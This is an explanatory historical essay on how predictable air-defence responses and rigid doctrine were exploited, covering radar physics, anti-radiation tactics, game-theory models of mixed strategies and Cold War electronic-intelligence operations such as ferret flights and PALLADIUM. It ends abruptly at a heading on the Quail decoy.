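# How predictable military defences and rigid doctrine have been exploited

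## Air-defence basics and what makes a defence predictable

Armed forces have often beaten an opponent by learning what it would do next, and some of the clearest cases come from air defence. For example, an attacker flies a drone towards a missile battery, and the crew switch on their radar to aim at it, as they were trained to do. An aircraft at a safe distance then launches a missile that follows the radar's beam back to the antenna and destroys it. Israel used drones in this way against Syrian missile batteries in the Bekaa Valley in 1982. Other attackers have exploited predictable bomber routes, patrol timetables and entire campaign plans.

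Such an attacker needs a *fixed response*, which is an action that a system, crew or command takes the same way whenever it detects the same trigger. Here the trigger is an approaching aircraft and the response is to transmit. Air defences have many fixed responses because they work in a set order and have very little time.

### How an air defence works

*Systems of Systems* (Mattes, 2019), a paper for American military planners, adopts a definition of air defence that includes personnel and procedures as well as equipment and weapons. It divides the work into surveillance, which finds and tracks aircraft; battle management, which decides which are threats and which weapon should engage them; and weapons control, which covers the steps from aiming to checking whether the target was shot down.

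Surveillance begins with radar, which sends out radio pulses and picks up their echoes. The delay gives the target's distance, and the direction of the antenna gives its bearing. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *IADS Radar Taxonomy*, a course reading, describes a chain of radars in which range falls and precision rises at each stage. An early-warning radar reaches about 700 km against a conventional fighter and gives bearing and distance but not height. An acquisition radar, with a range of 400 to 470 km, adds height. Finally, a fire-control radar, with a range of about 150 km, uses a narrow beam to track one target closely enough to guide a missile or gun to it. Each radar relies on the position supplied by the previous one, so a break early in the chain leaves the later radars without the information they need to aim.

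Operators must also interpret the echoes. In Mattes's example, an operator may treat three tracks close together as one object or as three aircraft, and the choice affects how many weapons the defence commits. Decoys, which are cheap objects or signals that imitate a real target, can exploit this uncertainty. A decoy need not have the target's shape. According to *Mockingbird vs. Russian Intelligence* (Safronov, 2026), the Estonian company Clarum Electronic Systems presented one in November 2026 that imitates the radio signals of an American HIMARS rocket launcher.

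In the next stage, a crew on the ground fires a surface-to-air missile (SAM) at an aircraft, usually with radar guidance. The standard historical example is the Soviet SA-2, which North Vietnam began to receive in 1965. A typical site there had six missiles on launchers, an early-warning radar and a guidance radar, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *SA-2 Surface-to-Air Missile*. The museum gives the early-warning radar's range as up to 70 miles (about 113 km), while the defence news site Army Recognition gives 275 km.

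*Anti-Aircraft Missile Forces and Anti-Aircraft Artillery* (Ashkerov, 1968), a Soviet pamphlet for general readers, describes the order of an engagement. When the long-range radars give warning, the senior commander orders the batteries to full readiness. Once the target comes within reach of a battery's own radar, the crew measure its height, speed and direction. They prepare a missile and launch it as the target enters the zone where they can hit it. The SA-2 flies unguided for about six seconds while its booster burns, and then the guidance radar steers it. The radar can steer up to three missiles at once against the same target. The crew must keep transmitting until the missile arrives.

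A battery that has fired all the missiles on its launchers cannot fire again until the crew reloads. According to Army Recognition, six spare missiles usually sit on trailers beside the launchers, which is roughly one more set. If an attacker gets the crew to fire the first set at drones, the real aircraft can attack during the reload.

Fighters form the other arm of the defence. In ground-controlled interception, a controller at a radar station follows both the intruder and the defending fighter on a display and steers the fighter to its target by radio. The pilot can keep the fighter's own radar off until the last moment, which gives the intruder little warning. But the pilot then depends on the controller's picture, so anyone who can falsify that picture can choose where the fighter goes. Fighters and missile units that share airspace also need a rule about who fires. In Ashkerov's account,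 missile units do not fire at any target that fighters are attacking.

### Why transmitting gives a radar away

Except for passive systems, a radar has to transmit to detect anything, and the transmission is easier to pick up than the echo. If a radar transmits with power *P* and its antenna concentrates the beam by a factor *G*, the beam spreads out so that the power crossing each square metre at distance *R* is *PG*/(4π*R*²). An aircraft with a radar cross-section σ (the area it presents as a reflector) sends some of this back, and the echo spreads out again on the return trip, so the power reaching the radar is *PG*σ/(4π*R*²)² per square metre. The signal at the aircraft falls with the square of the distance and the echo at the radar falls with the fourth power, so doubling the distance cuts the signal to a quarter and the echo to a sixteenth.

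A radar's signal is stronger when it reaches an aircraft than when its echo returns to the radar, by a factor of 4π*R*²/σ, where *R* is the range and σ is the aircraft's radar cross-section. For a cross-section of one square metre at 100 km, the signal at the aircraft is about 126 billion times as strong as the echo. The radar makes up part of the difference with a large antenna and a receiver matched to its own pulses, whereas the aircraft's warning receiver has to cover a wide band of frequencies and so takes in more noise. The warning receiver still has the advantage. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *From Radar to EW* gives the example of a stealth bomber that a radar would detect at tens of kilometres. The bomber's receiver could in theory detect the radar at thousands of kilometres, though the curve of the Earth reduces this to a few hundred.

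The pulses also reveal what type of radar sent them, because their frequency, length and repetition rate differ from type to type. The U.S. Air Force Academy's *Electromagnetic Support* explains how a warning receiver uses these measurements to identify the radar and its mode. A change from searching to tracking one target may mean that a launch is near. The receiver warns the crew during flight, but recognising the signals depends on electronic intelligence, the slower work of recording and analysing an opponent's radar signals.

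An anti-radiation missile attacks by homing on the same signals. As Ashkerov noted of all guidance of this type, the missile has nothing to follow when the target stops transmitting. Crews can therefore protect themselves through emission control, which means keeping radars and radios off except when they need them. But an SA-2 crew cannot defend anything without switching on its radar, and it loses its missile if it switches the radar off while the missile is in the air. The term *suppression of air defences* therefore covers attacks that frighten crews into switching off their radars as well as attacks that destroy the radars.

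Newer air-defence batteries depend less on their own radar transmissions to fire. The British defence institute RUSI (2019) points out that long-range Russian batteries can take target data from other sensors, including radar aircraft, and fire at targets beyond their own radar horizon. Mattes adds that a modern network runs many engagements in parallel, so the loss of one link seldom stops the rest. Most of the famous cases involve older, simpler systems, and the same tricks would probably achieve less against a well-connected defence today.

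### Device logic, drill and doctrine

Behaviour can become fixed at three levels: in the machine, in the crew's procedure, and in the command's plan of fighting.

*Device logic* is behaviour fixed in the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the computer of an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, and the battery shot it down. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait, and its flight path met criteria broad enough to cover many anti-radiation missiles from around the world. This was an accident, but an enemy who knew the criteria could in principle have flown a drone along a similar path to draw a missile. According to a recollection published by CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American defence against ballistic missiles from the 1970s. The Patriot and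 Safeguard logic is *hand-coded logic*, which engineers write as explicit rules. A machine may instead acquire its behaviour by training, without a written list of rules, and this behaviour is called a *learned policy*.

*Drill* is behaviour fixed in the crew's procedure, such as switching on the guidance radar whenever the warning radar reports an aircraft at a certain distance. Crews drill because they have no time to deliberate. The SA-2 could hit targets between about 5 and 19 miles away, and a jet flying straight at the battery at 900 km/h crosses that band in about 90 seconds. The missile's flight may take a third of that time. Ashkerov wanted each soldier to practise his duties until they reached "the point of being automatic".

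*Doctrine* makes behaviour predictable by fixing it in the command's plan. In December 1972 American B-52 bombers attacked Hanoi in three waves a night. Werrell (1988) recounts in *Archie, Flak, AAA, and SAM* that each wave came in on the same heading, made the same sharp turn after bombing and left by the same route. The North Vietnamese fired salvoes of missiles at the place where the bombers turned. They shot down nine B-52s in the first three nights, six of them on the third, when the loss rate reached 6.8 per cent of sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft). Attackers can be as predictable as defenders, sometimes because their equipment leaves them little choice. In 1941, for example, Soviet gunners massed their fire on the stretch where a bomber had to fly straight and level before releasing its bombs.

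The American command changed its plan on the fourth night. It sent fewer bombers in a single wave and varied their timing, headings and heights, and losses fell. Based on Werrell's account, the whole improvement cannot be attributed to the new routes, because the planners also chose different targets and dropped far more chaff, the metal strips that clutter a radar screen.

Most of the defences that people now call automated were run by crews following a procedure. Ashkerov uses the word "automatic" to describe soldiers. The SA-2's guidance radar could track targets automatically, but according to an enthusiasts' forum thread, *How does S-75 SAM's SNR-75/Fan Song radar works?*, operators first turned the radar by hand until the target sat in the middle of two screens. Exceptions included the American Cold War network SAGE, which could send steering commands straight to a fighter's autopilot,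 and Patriot, which in automatic mode could run an engagement with little human help.

Even with Patriot the levels overlapped, because the crews' drill was to accept what the device logic produced. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that "the operators were trained to trust the system's software" (quoted in MIT Technology Review). Mattes describes a general shift from operators performing each step to operators supervising, and concludes that attackers have fewer chances to fool the human. A defence can usually recover faster when the weakness is in the drill than when it is in the software. A crew who realise they have been firing at drones can change their procedure the same night, while a software fault usually has to wait for an engineer.

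### How exploitation works

An attacker who exploits a fixed response goes through roughly these steps:

1. Observe what the defender does, often through electronic intelligence.
2. Work out which trigger produces the response.
3. Set off the trigger at a chosen time and place.
4. Profit from the response, for instance by striking a radar that has just begun to transmit.
5. Lose the advantage when the defender notices and changes.

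North Vietnamese crews used this sequence against the Americans hunting them. American aircraft carried the Shrike, an early anti-radiation missile, and their crews tended to fire it when an SA-2 radar came on. Werrell writes that some SA-2 operators switched on their radar to provoke a launch, then switched it off before the missile arrived. This used up an American missile and left the battery intact. In 1968 the Americans introduced a more capable missile with a longer range. The Air Force Academy teaches the subject as a cycle of this kind, in which every technique is eventually countered. An ambush on a known route, like the one over Hanoi, needs no provocation and skips the third step of the sequence.

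Two other ways of beating a defence look similar from outside. *Saturation* means sending more targets at once than the defence can engage. An SA-2 battery guided its missiles against one target at a time, so if several aircraft arrived together from different directions, most of them could pass however cleverly the crew acted. *Avoidance* means flying around, beneath or between the defences. It depends on knowing where they are and how far they reach, and the defender need not react.

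One way to tell whether an attack exploited predictability is to ask whether it would still have worked if the defender had varied its behaviour. Saturation would, because it exhausts the defender's capacity. Provoking a crew into switching on its radar would often fail if the crew sometimes ignored the bait. Real operations mix these methods. A swarm of decoys, for example, may use up missiles and also provoke crews into revealing their radars, which makes it hard to say how much of the success came from predictability.

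### The evidence and its usual faults

The evidence includes mathematical theory, wartime loss tables, histories of single operations, press reports from current wars and experiments on learned systems. The military evidence has persistent faults. Most accounts come from the victors or from the side whose archives are open, and Werrell admits that his coverage of Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East draws mainly on one side. Claims of aircraft shot down also exceed recorded losses. North Vietnam claimed 81 aircraft in the December 1972 raids, including 38 B-52s, while the American figures are 27 and 15. Ashkerov told Soviet readers that the first missile usually brought down a lone aircraft. In Vietnam, where aircraft flew in groups, dodged and jammed, Werrell's figures are nearly 18 missiles for each aircraft shot down in 1965 and 107 in 1968. Current reporting can also be one-sided. *A Ukrainian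 Hornet drone hit a Russian radar* (Stanovych, 2026) describes a strike 120 km behind the front on what was "likely" a $100 million Nebo-M, and the officer who explains its purpose belongs to the attacking side. Failed attempts are the least documented. When a battery stays silent as a drone flies past, there is little to report, and without a count of such flights nobody can calculate how often provocation works.

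## When theory says a predictable response can be exploited

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. It can show when an opponent can exploit a fixed response, even without counts of real flights. In a two-person zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses. A very small game of this type can represent a missile battery that may be facing a decoy.

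### A battery, a raider and a decoy

A raider sends either a real aircraft or a decoy towards a battery, and the crew cannot tell which. They can switch on their fire-control radar and engage, or stay silent. The table gives illustrative results for the battery. The raider's result is the same number with the sign reversed.

| | Raider sends a real aircraft | Raider sends a decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Battery radiates | +3 | −2 |
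| Battery stays silent | −3 | 0 |

If the crew turns on its radar, it has a good chance of shooting down a real aircraft, but against a decoy it wastes missiles and shows the enemy where the radar is. Keeping the radar off avoids both problems but lets a real aircraft through.

Suppose the crew's drill is to radiate at every contact. A raider who knows this sends only decoys, and the battery gets −2 each time. If the crew never radiate, the raider sends real aircraft and the battery gets −3.

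The crew can do better by mixing the two. If they radiate with probability *p*, their average result is 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 6*p* − 3 against a real aircraft and −2*p* against a decoy. Raising *p* improves the first figure and worsens the second, so the crew protect themselves best at *p* = 3/8, where the two are equal. Their average is then −0.75 whatever the raider sends. Knowing this probability does not help the raider, provided it cannot tell what the crew will do this time.

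The raider can make the same calculation. If it sends a real aircraft with probability *q*, the battery averages 5*q* − 2 by radiating and −3*q* by staying silent. These are equal at *q* = 1/4, where the battery again averages −0.75, called the value of the game. The battery loses on average even when it plays well, because these payoffs favour the raider. If it always radiates, it loses a further 1.25 per encounter.

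Suppose we change only the payoff for radiating at a decoy, so that the battery gains +1 with no loss, perhaps because the decoy is expensive and the crew can destroy it with cheap ammunition. Radiating is now better than silence against both a real aircraft and a decoy, so the crew should always radiate. The raider's best reply is still the decoy, which gives the battery +1. The raider can predict the crew's response perfectly but cannot exploit it.

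### The condition for exploitability

A fixed response hurts the defender only if the opponent's best reply to it leaves the defender worse off than mixing would. If *v* is the value of the game and *m* is the worst result the fixed response can bring, the defender loses *v* − *m* by being predictable. This loss is −0.75 − (−2) = 1.25 in the first game. It is zero in the second because that game has a *saddle point*, a pair of choices from which neither side can gain by changing alone.

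The extra loss from always radiating also depends on *c*, the battery's loss when it radiates at a decoy. If the other three numbers from the first table stay the same, the safe rate of radiating is 3/(6 + *c*), and the extra loss from always radiating is *c*(3 + *c*)/(6 + *c*). With *c* = 2 the extra loss is 1.25, as before, but with *c* = 0.1 it is only about 0.05. So a drill is exploitable whenever *c* is above zero, but the extra loss is small when *c* is small. A defender who cannot vary the drill can therefore try to reduce *c*, for example by taking target data from other sensors, as long-range Russian batteries can.

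### Measures and countermeasures at sea

Wartime analysts met this problem in the campaign against submarines. Morse and Kimball (1951) based *Methods of Operations Research* mainly on their work for the U.S. Navy's operations research group. They considered an enemy who might use a new measure, and a countermeasure that helps against that measure but is a handicap otherwise. In what they called the "definite case", each side has one best tactic and can stick to it even if the other side knows. In the "indefinite case", each side should alternate its tactics at random, in proportions worked out beforehand.

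In one worked example, the enemy does best to use a measure a quarter of the time, and the other side does best to use the countermeasure half the time. The other side should always use the countermeasure if the enemy raises its rate to a half, and never use it if the enemy drops to a tenth. Each choice has to be random, because an opponent can also learn a regular pattern of alternation.

Morse and Kimball advised leaving the safe mixture only when reasonably sure that the enemy had left its own. In the decoy game, if the raider sends real aircraft half the time, a battery that always radiates averages +0.5, while one that keeps to the safe mixture still averages −0.75. But a crew that switches to always radiating is predictable again, and the raider can go back to decoys.

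Morse and Kimball's most practical example is an aircraft guarding a long channel against a submarine that can travel only a limited distance under water. If the aircraft always patrols the narrowest part, the submarine dives there and passes. The patrol must therefore move from day to day over a stretch longer than the submarine's underwater range. They found that the aircraft should visit each part of that stretch in inverse proportion to the chance of detection there, so that it patrols more often where it is less likely to spot the submarine. Otherwise the submarine would surface in those places.

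If the chance *P* of spotting a surfaced submarine is the same everywhere in a channel of length *L*, and the submarine has an underwater range of *a*, the best random patrol makes contact with probability *P*(1 − *a*/*L*). With *P* = 0.8, a channel of 100 km and an underwater range of 40 km, the probability is 0.48. A patrol on a fixed line that the submarine's captain knows would have no chance of making contact.

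A weapon that can respond in only one way cannot use a mixed strategy. The German T-5 torpedo listened for noise and steered towards it, so Allied escorts towed a noisemaker louder than their propellers. The Americans had worked out the torpedo's probable design from espionage and prisoners' descriptions, and had finished most of their calculations and tests before it entered service. The torpedo sank a few destroyers before they received noisemakers. According to Morse and Kimball, it never hit a destroyer towing the noisemaker as instructed, although U-boats fired many at such ships.

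### Planning against capabilities

Haywood's *Military Decision and Game Theory* (1954) applied the same mathematics to the decisions of commanders on land and at sea. American doctrine told a commander to choose the course with the greatest promise of success given what the enemy was capable of doing, whatever the enemy seemed to intend. CIA's *Notes on Intelligence Estimates* says that the commander studies every line of action open to the command in light of each enemy capability. The result is in effect a payoff table, from which a cautious commander picks the course whose worst outcome is least bad.

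In the decoy game this rule selects always radiating, since −2 is better than −3. It protects the crew from misjudging the raider's intentions, but it also commits them to a choice that the raider can work out. Haywood judged the doctrine conservative and used game theory to analyse the risk of departing from it. A battery crew who stay silent because they expect a decoy do 2 points better than if they had radiated when they are right, and 6 points worse when they are wrong. Silence is therefore the better choice only when they put the chance of a real aircraft below one in four.

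A predictable doctrine gives the enemy nothing to exploit when the game has a saddle point. The standard example is the Battle of the Bismarck Sea in early 1943, when a Japanese convoy was to carry troops from Rabaul to Lae in New Guinea. Bainbridge (2016) notes in *Battle Strategies in the Bismarck Sea* that radio intercepts had given the Americans the starting point, the destination and the date, but they still had to guess whether the convoy would take the northern or the southern route. In the usual version of the game, the payoff is the number of days of bombing. Searching the north first gives two days whichever way the convoy goes, while searching the south first gives three days if it goes south and one if it goes north. The Japanese never do worse by going north, so both sides choose north, and either could have announced its choice in advance without doing worse.

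Historical examples like these are weak evidence that commanders reasoned as the theory recommends. *Military Decision, Game Theory and Intelligence*, a later comment on Haywood, reports that facts revealed long afterwards offer a new understanding of the history and bear on the core of the argument. A commander who is reading the enemy's messages may be playing a different game from the one shown in the table.

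In *Can Two Person Zero Sum Game Theory Improve Military Decision-Making* (2003), Cantwell, a U.S. Army officer, applied game theory to the Tannenberg campaign of 1914, in which Germany faced two Russian armies in East Prussia. Cantwell set four German courses of action against six Russian ones and ranked the 24 outcomes from 1 to 24. The solution was for the Germans to defend along the Vistula about 92 per cent of the time and attack in the north about 8 per cent. This gave an average rank of 9.46, compared with a guaranteed 9 for always defending.

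The percentages mean little, because the ranking treats every step between outcomes as equally large. The existence of a saddle point depends only on the order of the outcomes, so if the ranking is right, Cantwell's table can support the conclusion that secrecy had some value to both sides, but it cannot show how much. The table also rules out the attack in the south that the Germans actually made, because defending on the Vistula ranks higher against every Russian choice. The attack succeeded, which some historians credit to the Russians' failure to press forward in the north. A German commander who planned only against Russian capabilities would have missed that victory.

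### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that the raider already knows the battery's policy, but learning it takes time. A crew that always radiates is easy to spot, because a crew radiating at the safe rate of 3/8 would radiate in five straight encounters less than 1% of the time. Smaller departures from the safe rate are much harder to detect. A raider would need roughly 60 encounters to distinguish a crew that radiates half the time from one that keeps to 3/8, and the crew might change its habits before then.

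Organisations can take longer to respond to a pattern than they would need to detect it statistically. In early 1943 Allied aircraft began hunting U-boats using radar with a wavelength of about 10 cm, which German warning receivers could not detect. The German air force captured a set at Rotterdam that March and soon understood it, but Morse and Kimball report that the news took six months to reach the navy. Effective receivers entered service only in April 1944, so for about a year the Allies could keep searching in the same way without an effective German countermeasure.

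Several squadrons then overreacted to reports of the new receiver by turning their radars off before there was any need. Morse and Kimball calculated that the loss of radar made the aircraft two or three times less effective. They recommended that a force try both tactics every month and favour the one that works better. Even when the evidence is strong, it should keep using the other about a tenth as often, so as to notice if the enemy changes. It should drop a tactic completely only after several months of consistent results, supported by other intelligence.

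The payoffs are also uncertain, and the two sides may disagree about what counts as a loss. Mesic and Hamilton (2004), in *A Simple Game-Theoretic Approach to Suppression of Enemy Defenses*, treat attacks on air defences as a game and point out that a defender who decides not to launch is already paralysed, which is a worthwhile result for the attacker. The defender may instead see silence as a way to save the battery for later. If the battery loses only 1 point instead of 3 for letting a real aircraft through, the safe rate of radiating falls from 3/8 to 1/6. An attacker who misjudges the defender's aims will therefore be wrong about how often the bait should work.

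Real crews also have more than two choices. Morse and Kimball calculated that an aircraft that switched its radar on for two or three sweeps every minute or two could, with a well-chosen schedule, approach a U-boat undetected up to 70 per cent of the time. That figure applied to receivers with a narrow, rotating antenna, which had to be pointing towards the aircraft during a sweep. If a battery has a limited number of missiles, each engagement also changes the payoffs of the next.

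People find it hard to act at random and tend to alternate too often. A crew could draw one of eight cards, three of them marked "radiate", but if a bomber got through, their commander would have to explain that the crew had decided by drawing a card. Haywood thought mixed strategies were harder to apply than the rest of the theory, though perhaps useful for small military organisations. A likely reason is that a small unit meets the same situation many times, so its average result matters, whereas a general may fight only one campaign like Tannenberg.

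Friendly forces also need to know what a battery will do. Fighter pilots have to know when missile crews will hold their fire, and neighbouring batteries have to know which part of the sky someone else is covering. The payoffs should include the value of this predictability. In the decoy game, if regular behaviour is worth more than 1.25 points per encounter to the rest of the force, the battery should always radiate, even though the raider knows it will. A headquarters can keep some of the benefits of both predictability and randomness by drawing lots for a whole sector and telling its own units the result, as long as the enemy cannot read the message.

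## Provoking radars on purpose with ferret flights, false targets and decoys

The decoy game assumes that the raider knows how the battery will behave. During the Cold War, the United States tried to learn how Soviet air defences behaved by provoking them and recording their reactions. These operations are the closest thing to experiments on an opponent, because the same side chose the stimulus and recorded the response. The comparison is loose, since some trials happened only once and the defender could choose not to respond.

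### Ferret flights

A ferret was an aircraft full of radio receivers that flew along a hostile border, and sometimes across it, to record radar and radio signals. The U.S. Air Force was flying ferrets against the Soviet Union by 1947, according to Peterson's *Maybe You Had to Be There*, a declassified National Security Agency (NSA) history. The early crews flew to within 15 or 20 miles of foreign coasts under the cover story that they were studying the weather.

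One early aircraft carried search receivers, pulse analysers, a device for measuring pulse rate and a recorder that wrote in ink on tape, as Farquhar notes in *A Need to Know*. The article *ELINT A Scientific System* lists what analysts wanted from such equipment: a radar's frequency, the rate, length and shape of its pulses, and its antenna pattern.

Some of a radar's limits follow from these figures. At 300 pulses a second, an echo can return before the next pulse only if it comes from within 500 km. If each pulse lasts two microseconds, a simple radar cannot separate two aircraft on the same bearing that are less than 300 m apart.

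While the aircraft recorded the radar signals, American listening stations recorded what Soviet operators and pilots reported about the aircraft. These reports could show when the defence first detected an intruder, how well it tracked the intruder and how soon fighters arrived. On 8 April 1950 Soviet fighters shot down a U.S. Navy Privateer with ten men aboard off the coast of Latvia. Peterson writes that Soviet stations had tracked what was probably this aircraft for 15 minutes, about five hours into its flight. They reported its position once more about two hours later, around the time of the attack. They first reported a fighter 26 minutes before the attack.

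A gap in Soviet radar coverage might explain the long silence between the two reports, or the Americans might have missed some messages. In those years, staff at the listening stations apparently did not know when or where the ferrets would fly, and had to work out afterwards which reports belonged to which aircraft.

Ferret crews did not always want a reaction. Hush-Kit's *10 Times the Soviets Shot Down US Warplanes in the Cold War* (2025) describes most Privateer missions as attempts to provoke an interception and record the radio traffic. But crews of the later RB-47H, a converted jet bomber, flew thousands of missions at night and in radio silence, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing RB-47H Stratojet*. Some losses also resulted from navigation errors. In September 1958, Soviet fighters shot down a C-130 over Armenia, killing 17. Its crew had orders to stay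 100 miles from the border, but NSA's *Dedication and Sacrifice* suggests that they may have followed a Soviet radio beacon on a frequency close to that of a Turkish one.

After that loss the Air Force's director of intelligence stopped all such flights in the programme and asked whether they were worth the risk. A study found that aircraft intercepted far more than fixed stations did, and the flights resumed. In the programme's first six months in Europe, in 1957, two aircraft had flown 97 missions and recorded 1,535 hours of signals.

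Estimates of aircraft losses vary with what the historian counts. Peterson counts 13 American reconnaissance aircraft that Soviet forces shot down between 1950 and 1964. The NSA counts more than 40 reconnaissance aircraft lost to any attacker in Europe and the Pacific between 1945 and 1977. Cover stories still confuse the record, and the Naval History and Heritage Command's *A Brief History of U.S. Navy Cold War Aviation Incidents* warns that its list may be incomplete. Deseret News' *Spy Flights Tested Defenses of Soviets During Cold War* summarises a press investigation that found at least 31 flights shot down with 252 men aboard, of whom 138 remained unaccounted for. The investigation put the total number of flights in the thousands. If that means at least 2,000, fewer than 1.6 per cent were shot down, compared with 6.8 per cent of B-52 sorties on the worst night over Hanoi.

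### Measuring how far a radar could see

Basic recordings identified a radar but gave only a rough idea of its range. Analysts needed its power and the exact shape of its beam to estimate the range better. *Quality ELINT* (Nance, 1968) explains how the CIA measured both from the air. If an aircraft at distance *R* measures a power of *S* per square metre, the radar is sending 4π*R*²*S* in that direction. The crew must know the aircraft's position precisely, because a 5 per cent error in the distance produces an error of about 10 per cent in the power.

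The first attempt, in 1958, concerned a Soviet radar called Bar Lock, which American intelligence believed was there to track the U-2 spy plane. Estimates based largely on photographs put the power of each of its five transmitters as high as 5 megawatts. Measurements from a cargo aircraft flying through the air corridors to Berlin put it at somewhat less than 1 megawatt. Since a radar's range rises with the fourth root of its power, the higher estimate would have exaggerated the range by about half, other things being equal.

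From 1963 the CIA flew aircraft with better instruments to measure radars from Cuba to Sakhalin. Some projects needed fewer than six missions and others more than 40, partly because a radar might not be transmitting at the right time or in the right direction. The aircraft often could not fly over the radar, so they measured only the lowest 15 degrees of the beam. Nance considered this part the most useful because radars first detect targets there.

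The measurements showed that Soviet radars covered low altitudes much better than analysts had thought. Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American nuclear bombers, changed its war plans so that crews would fly much lower. This account comes from *Engineering in the CIA* (1999) by Gene Poteat, a CIA engineer who worked on the measurements.

Poteat (2014), in *Scientific and Technical Intelligence*, describes a simple test of whether Tall King, a powerful Soviet early-warning radar, could measure height as well as bearing and distance. An RB-47 over the Sea of Japan suddenly descended 5,000 feet and climbed back, and an NSA station heard the Soviet operators report the change. Poteat treats this as settling the question. The report showed that the Soviet defences could measure height, but a separate height-finding radar near the Tall King would have led to the same report.

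### PALLADIUM's false aircraft

The measurements did not cover the radar's receiver, which emits no signal for an aircraft to record. The CIA needed to know how faint an echo Soviet radars and their operators could detect, because it was developing Oxcart, a reconnaissance aircraft meant to be nearly invisible to radar. To find out, Poteat's team made false aircraft appear on the Soviet radars in a project called PALLADIUM.

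The equipment received a radar's pulse, held it in a variable delay line and sent it back as a false echo. Each extra microsecond of delay makes the false target appear 150 m farther away. To make the false target approach at 900 km/h, the engineer shortens the delay by about 1.7 microseconds every second. A false target that appears closer to the radar than the transmitter is needs a delay of almost a full pulse interval, so that the echo arrives just after the radar sends its next pulse. This works only if the radar sends pulses at predictable intervals.

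The strength of the returned signal set the ghost's apparent size. The earlier flights had measured the radar's power and beam, so the team could calculate how strong an echo an aircraft of any radar cross-section would produce. This let them imitate anything from a large aircraft to one that the radar would miss.

The Americans then had to find out which ghosts the Soviet operators saw. An NSA team intercepted the links on which the operators reported their tracks, and the smallest ghost reported showed what the radar and its crew could detect together. The method could not show how much of this was due to the receiver and how much to the operator's skill, but Oxcart would have had to evade both. It worked only if the operators reported the ghosts over a link that the Americans could intercept, rather than ignoring them or using a telephone line.

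During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Poteat's team used the system to test the SA-2's radar. They put it on a destroyer that stayed out of sight of the radars near Havana, with only its antenna above the horizon, and created a false radar target that looked like an American fighter flying in from Key West. The team expected the early-warning radar to detect the false target and the missile crews to switch on their own radars in response. A submarine in Havana Bay was then to surface and release balloons carrying metal spheres of different sizes, which would rise into the false target's path and the beams of the missile crews' radars. The smallest sphere the crews reported would indicate the size of the smallest aircraft they could detect and track.

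Spheres suit this purpose because they reflect radar equally from every side. When a sphere is much larger than the radar's wavelength, its radar cross-section equals the area of a circle of the same diameter, so a sphere one metre across has a cross-section of about 0.79 square metres. A sphere half as wide has a quarter of that cross-section, and the radar should lose it at about 71 per cent of the distance at which it loses the larger one.

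Cuban fighters took off to intercept the ghost, and the engineers kept it just ahead of them. When one pilot radioed that he had the intruder in sight and was about to fire, the team switched the ghost off. The pilot cannot have seen an aircraft, so at least one of the responses the Americans recorded that day was mistaken. Operators report what they believe they see, and a ghost on the controller's screen may have led the pilot to expect a target.

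Poteat writes that the test gave the team the answers they wanted, but the account is a participant's memoir written decades later, and it omits the figures needed to check this, including the size of the smallest sphere. The team concluded that Soviet radars would detect and track Oxcart as soon as it came over the horizon. This conclusion is more believable because it was unwelcome to the team's own side. The measurements also gave designers of later stealth aircraft a target, which Poteat says the F-117 was the first to meet.

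The operation was also risky. The day before, Cuban fighters had fired on a Liberian-registered freighter, and the team thought the fighters might attack an American ship. A Cuban or Soviet commander who mistook the false target for a real aircraft would have thought an American fighter was entering Cuban airspace during a nuclear crisis.

### Drones sent to be shot down

Some signals exist only while a missile is in the air. Soohoo explains in *An Elint Vigil, Unmanned* that such signals from surface-to-air missiles are especially hard to record because they are weak and crews seldom fire the missiles. The extreme case is the SA-2's fuze, which detects the target by radio and sets off the warhead as the missile passes, so the best place to record its signal is on board the target.

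The Air Force and the CIA therefore sent unmanned aircraft over North Vietnam for missile crews to shoot at. In an operation called United Effort, they used three modified Ryan drones, each carrying a receiver for the missile's signals and equipment that made the drone look larger on radar. All three receivers overheated and failed on their first missions, according to the website Weapons and Warfare. But one flight in October brought back a photograph of an SA-2 missile seconds before it exploded, according to Trench Art's *To Save Crews from Deadly Missiles Over Vietnam*.

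On 13 February 1966 a repaired drone flew into North Vietnam, and a missile battery fired at it. Just before the missile destroyed it, the drone picked up a signal and relayed it to an EB-66 electronic-warfare aircraft. The National Interest's *In 1966, U.S. Air Force Drones Tricked North Vietnamese Missileers* identifies this as the fuze signal, as does Trench Art's nearly identical account. Weapons and Warfare instead describes the command link the guidance radar used to steer the missile. The drone may have relayed both signals, but they call for different countermeasures.

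A single successful flight was valuable because every missile with the same fuze sends the same kind of signal, so one good recording describes them all until the designers change the fuze. Learning a crew's drill would take many more trials. If a battery fired at 20 drones out of 20, the true rate at which it fires could still be as low as 86 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Even that estimate assumes the crew, their orders and their supply of missiles stay the same.

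The method also needs an opponent who is willing to shoot. Soohoo notes that newer versions of the SA-2 were in service only in the Soviet Union and a few allied countries, such as East Germany. To learn about them, the Americans left an unmanned receiver listening for faint signals from occasional maintenance tests.

### Defenders who hold back

A provocation shows only how a defence responds to one stimulus on one day, not the frequencies or ways of operating that the defender is saving for war. The American trade magazine Electronics (1964) reported that Soviet crews typically kept their transmitters off until the last minute, so an American aircraft might have to risk entering Soviet airspace to record the radars that tracked targets and directed fighters, or the command signals to missiles. American forces tended to leave everything switched on, so Soviet aircraft could learn a great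 deal from 100 miles offshore.

When a radar stays silent, the attacker cannot tell whether the crew has failed to notice the aircraft or has orders to wait. Attackers can get around this problem by recording radar signals during real attacks, when crews have more reason to use everything they have. In a project called See Top, an American aircraft over the Gulf of Tonkin measured SA-2 radars while other aircraft were bombing the Hanoi and Haiphong area. Nance writes that engineers used the results to develop guidance for new anti-radiation missiles.

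Soviet commanders also knew about some of the reconnaissance flights, according to the NSA history, and could have chosen what to let them record. Poteat also recalled that a large Soviet radar called Hen House tracked American reconnaissance satellites from their first orbit. When a launch in California was delayed, the radar switched off, and it came back on at the moment of lift-off. He concluded that Soviet spies were reporting on the launches. A defence with that much notice of a ferret flight could hide its newest radar or deliberately react slowly. Neither of Poteat's accounts describes such deception, though it would be hard to recognise if done convincingly.

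### Quail, a decoy in place of a bomber

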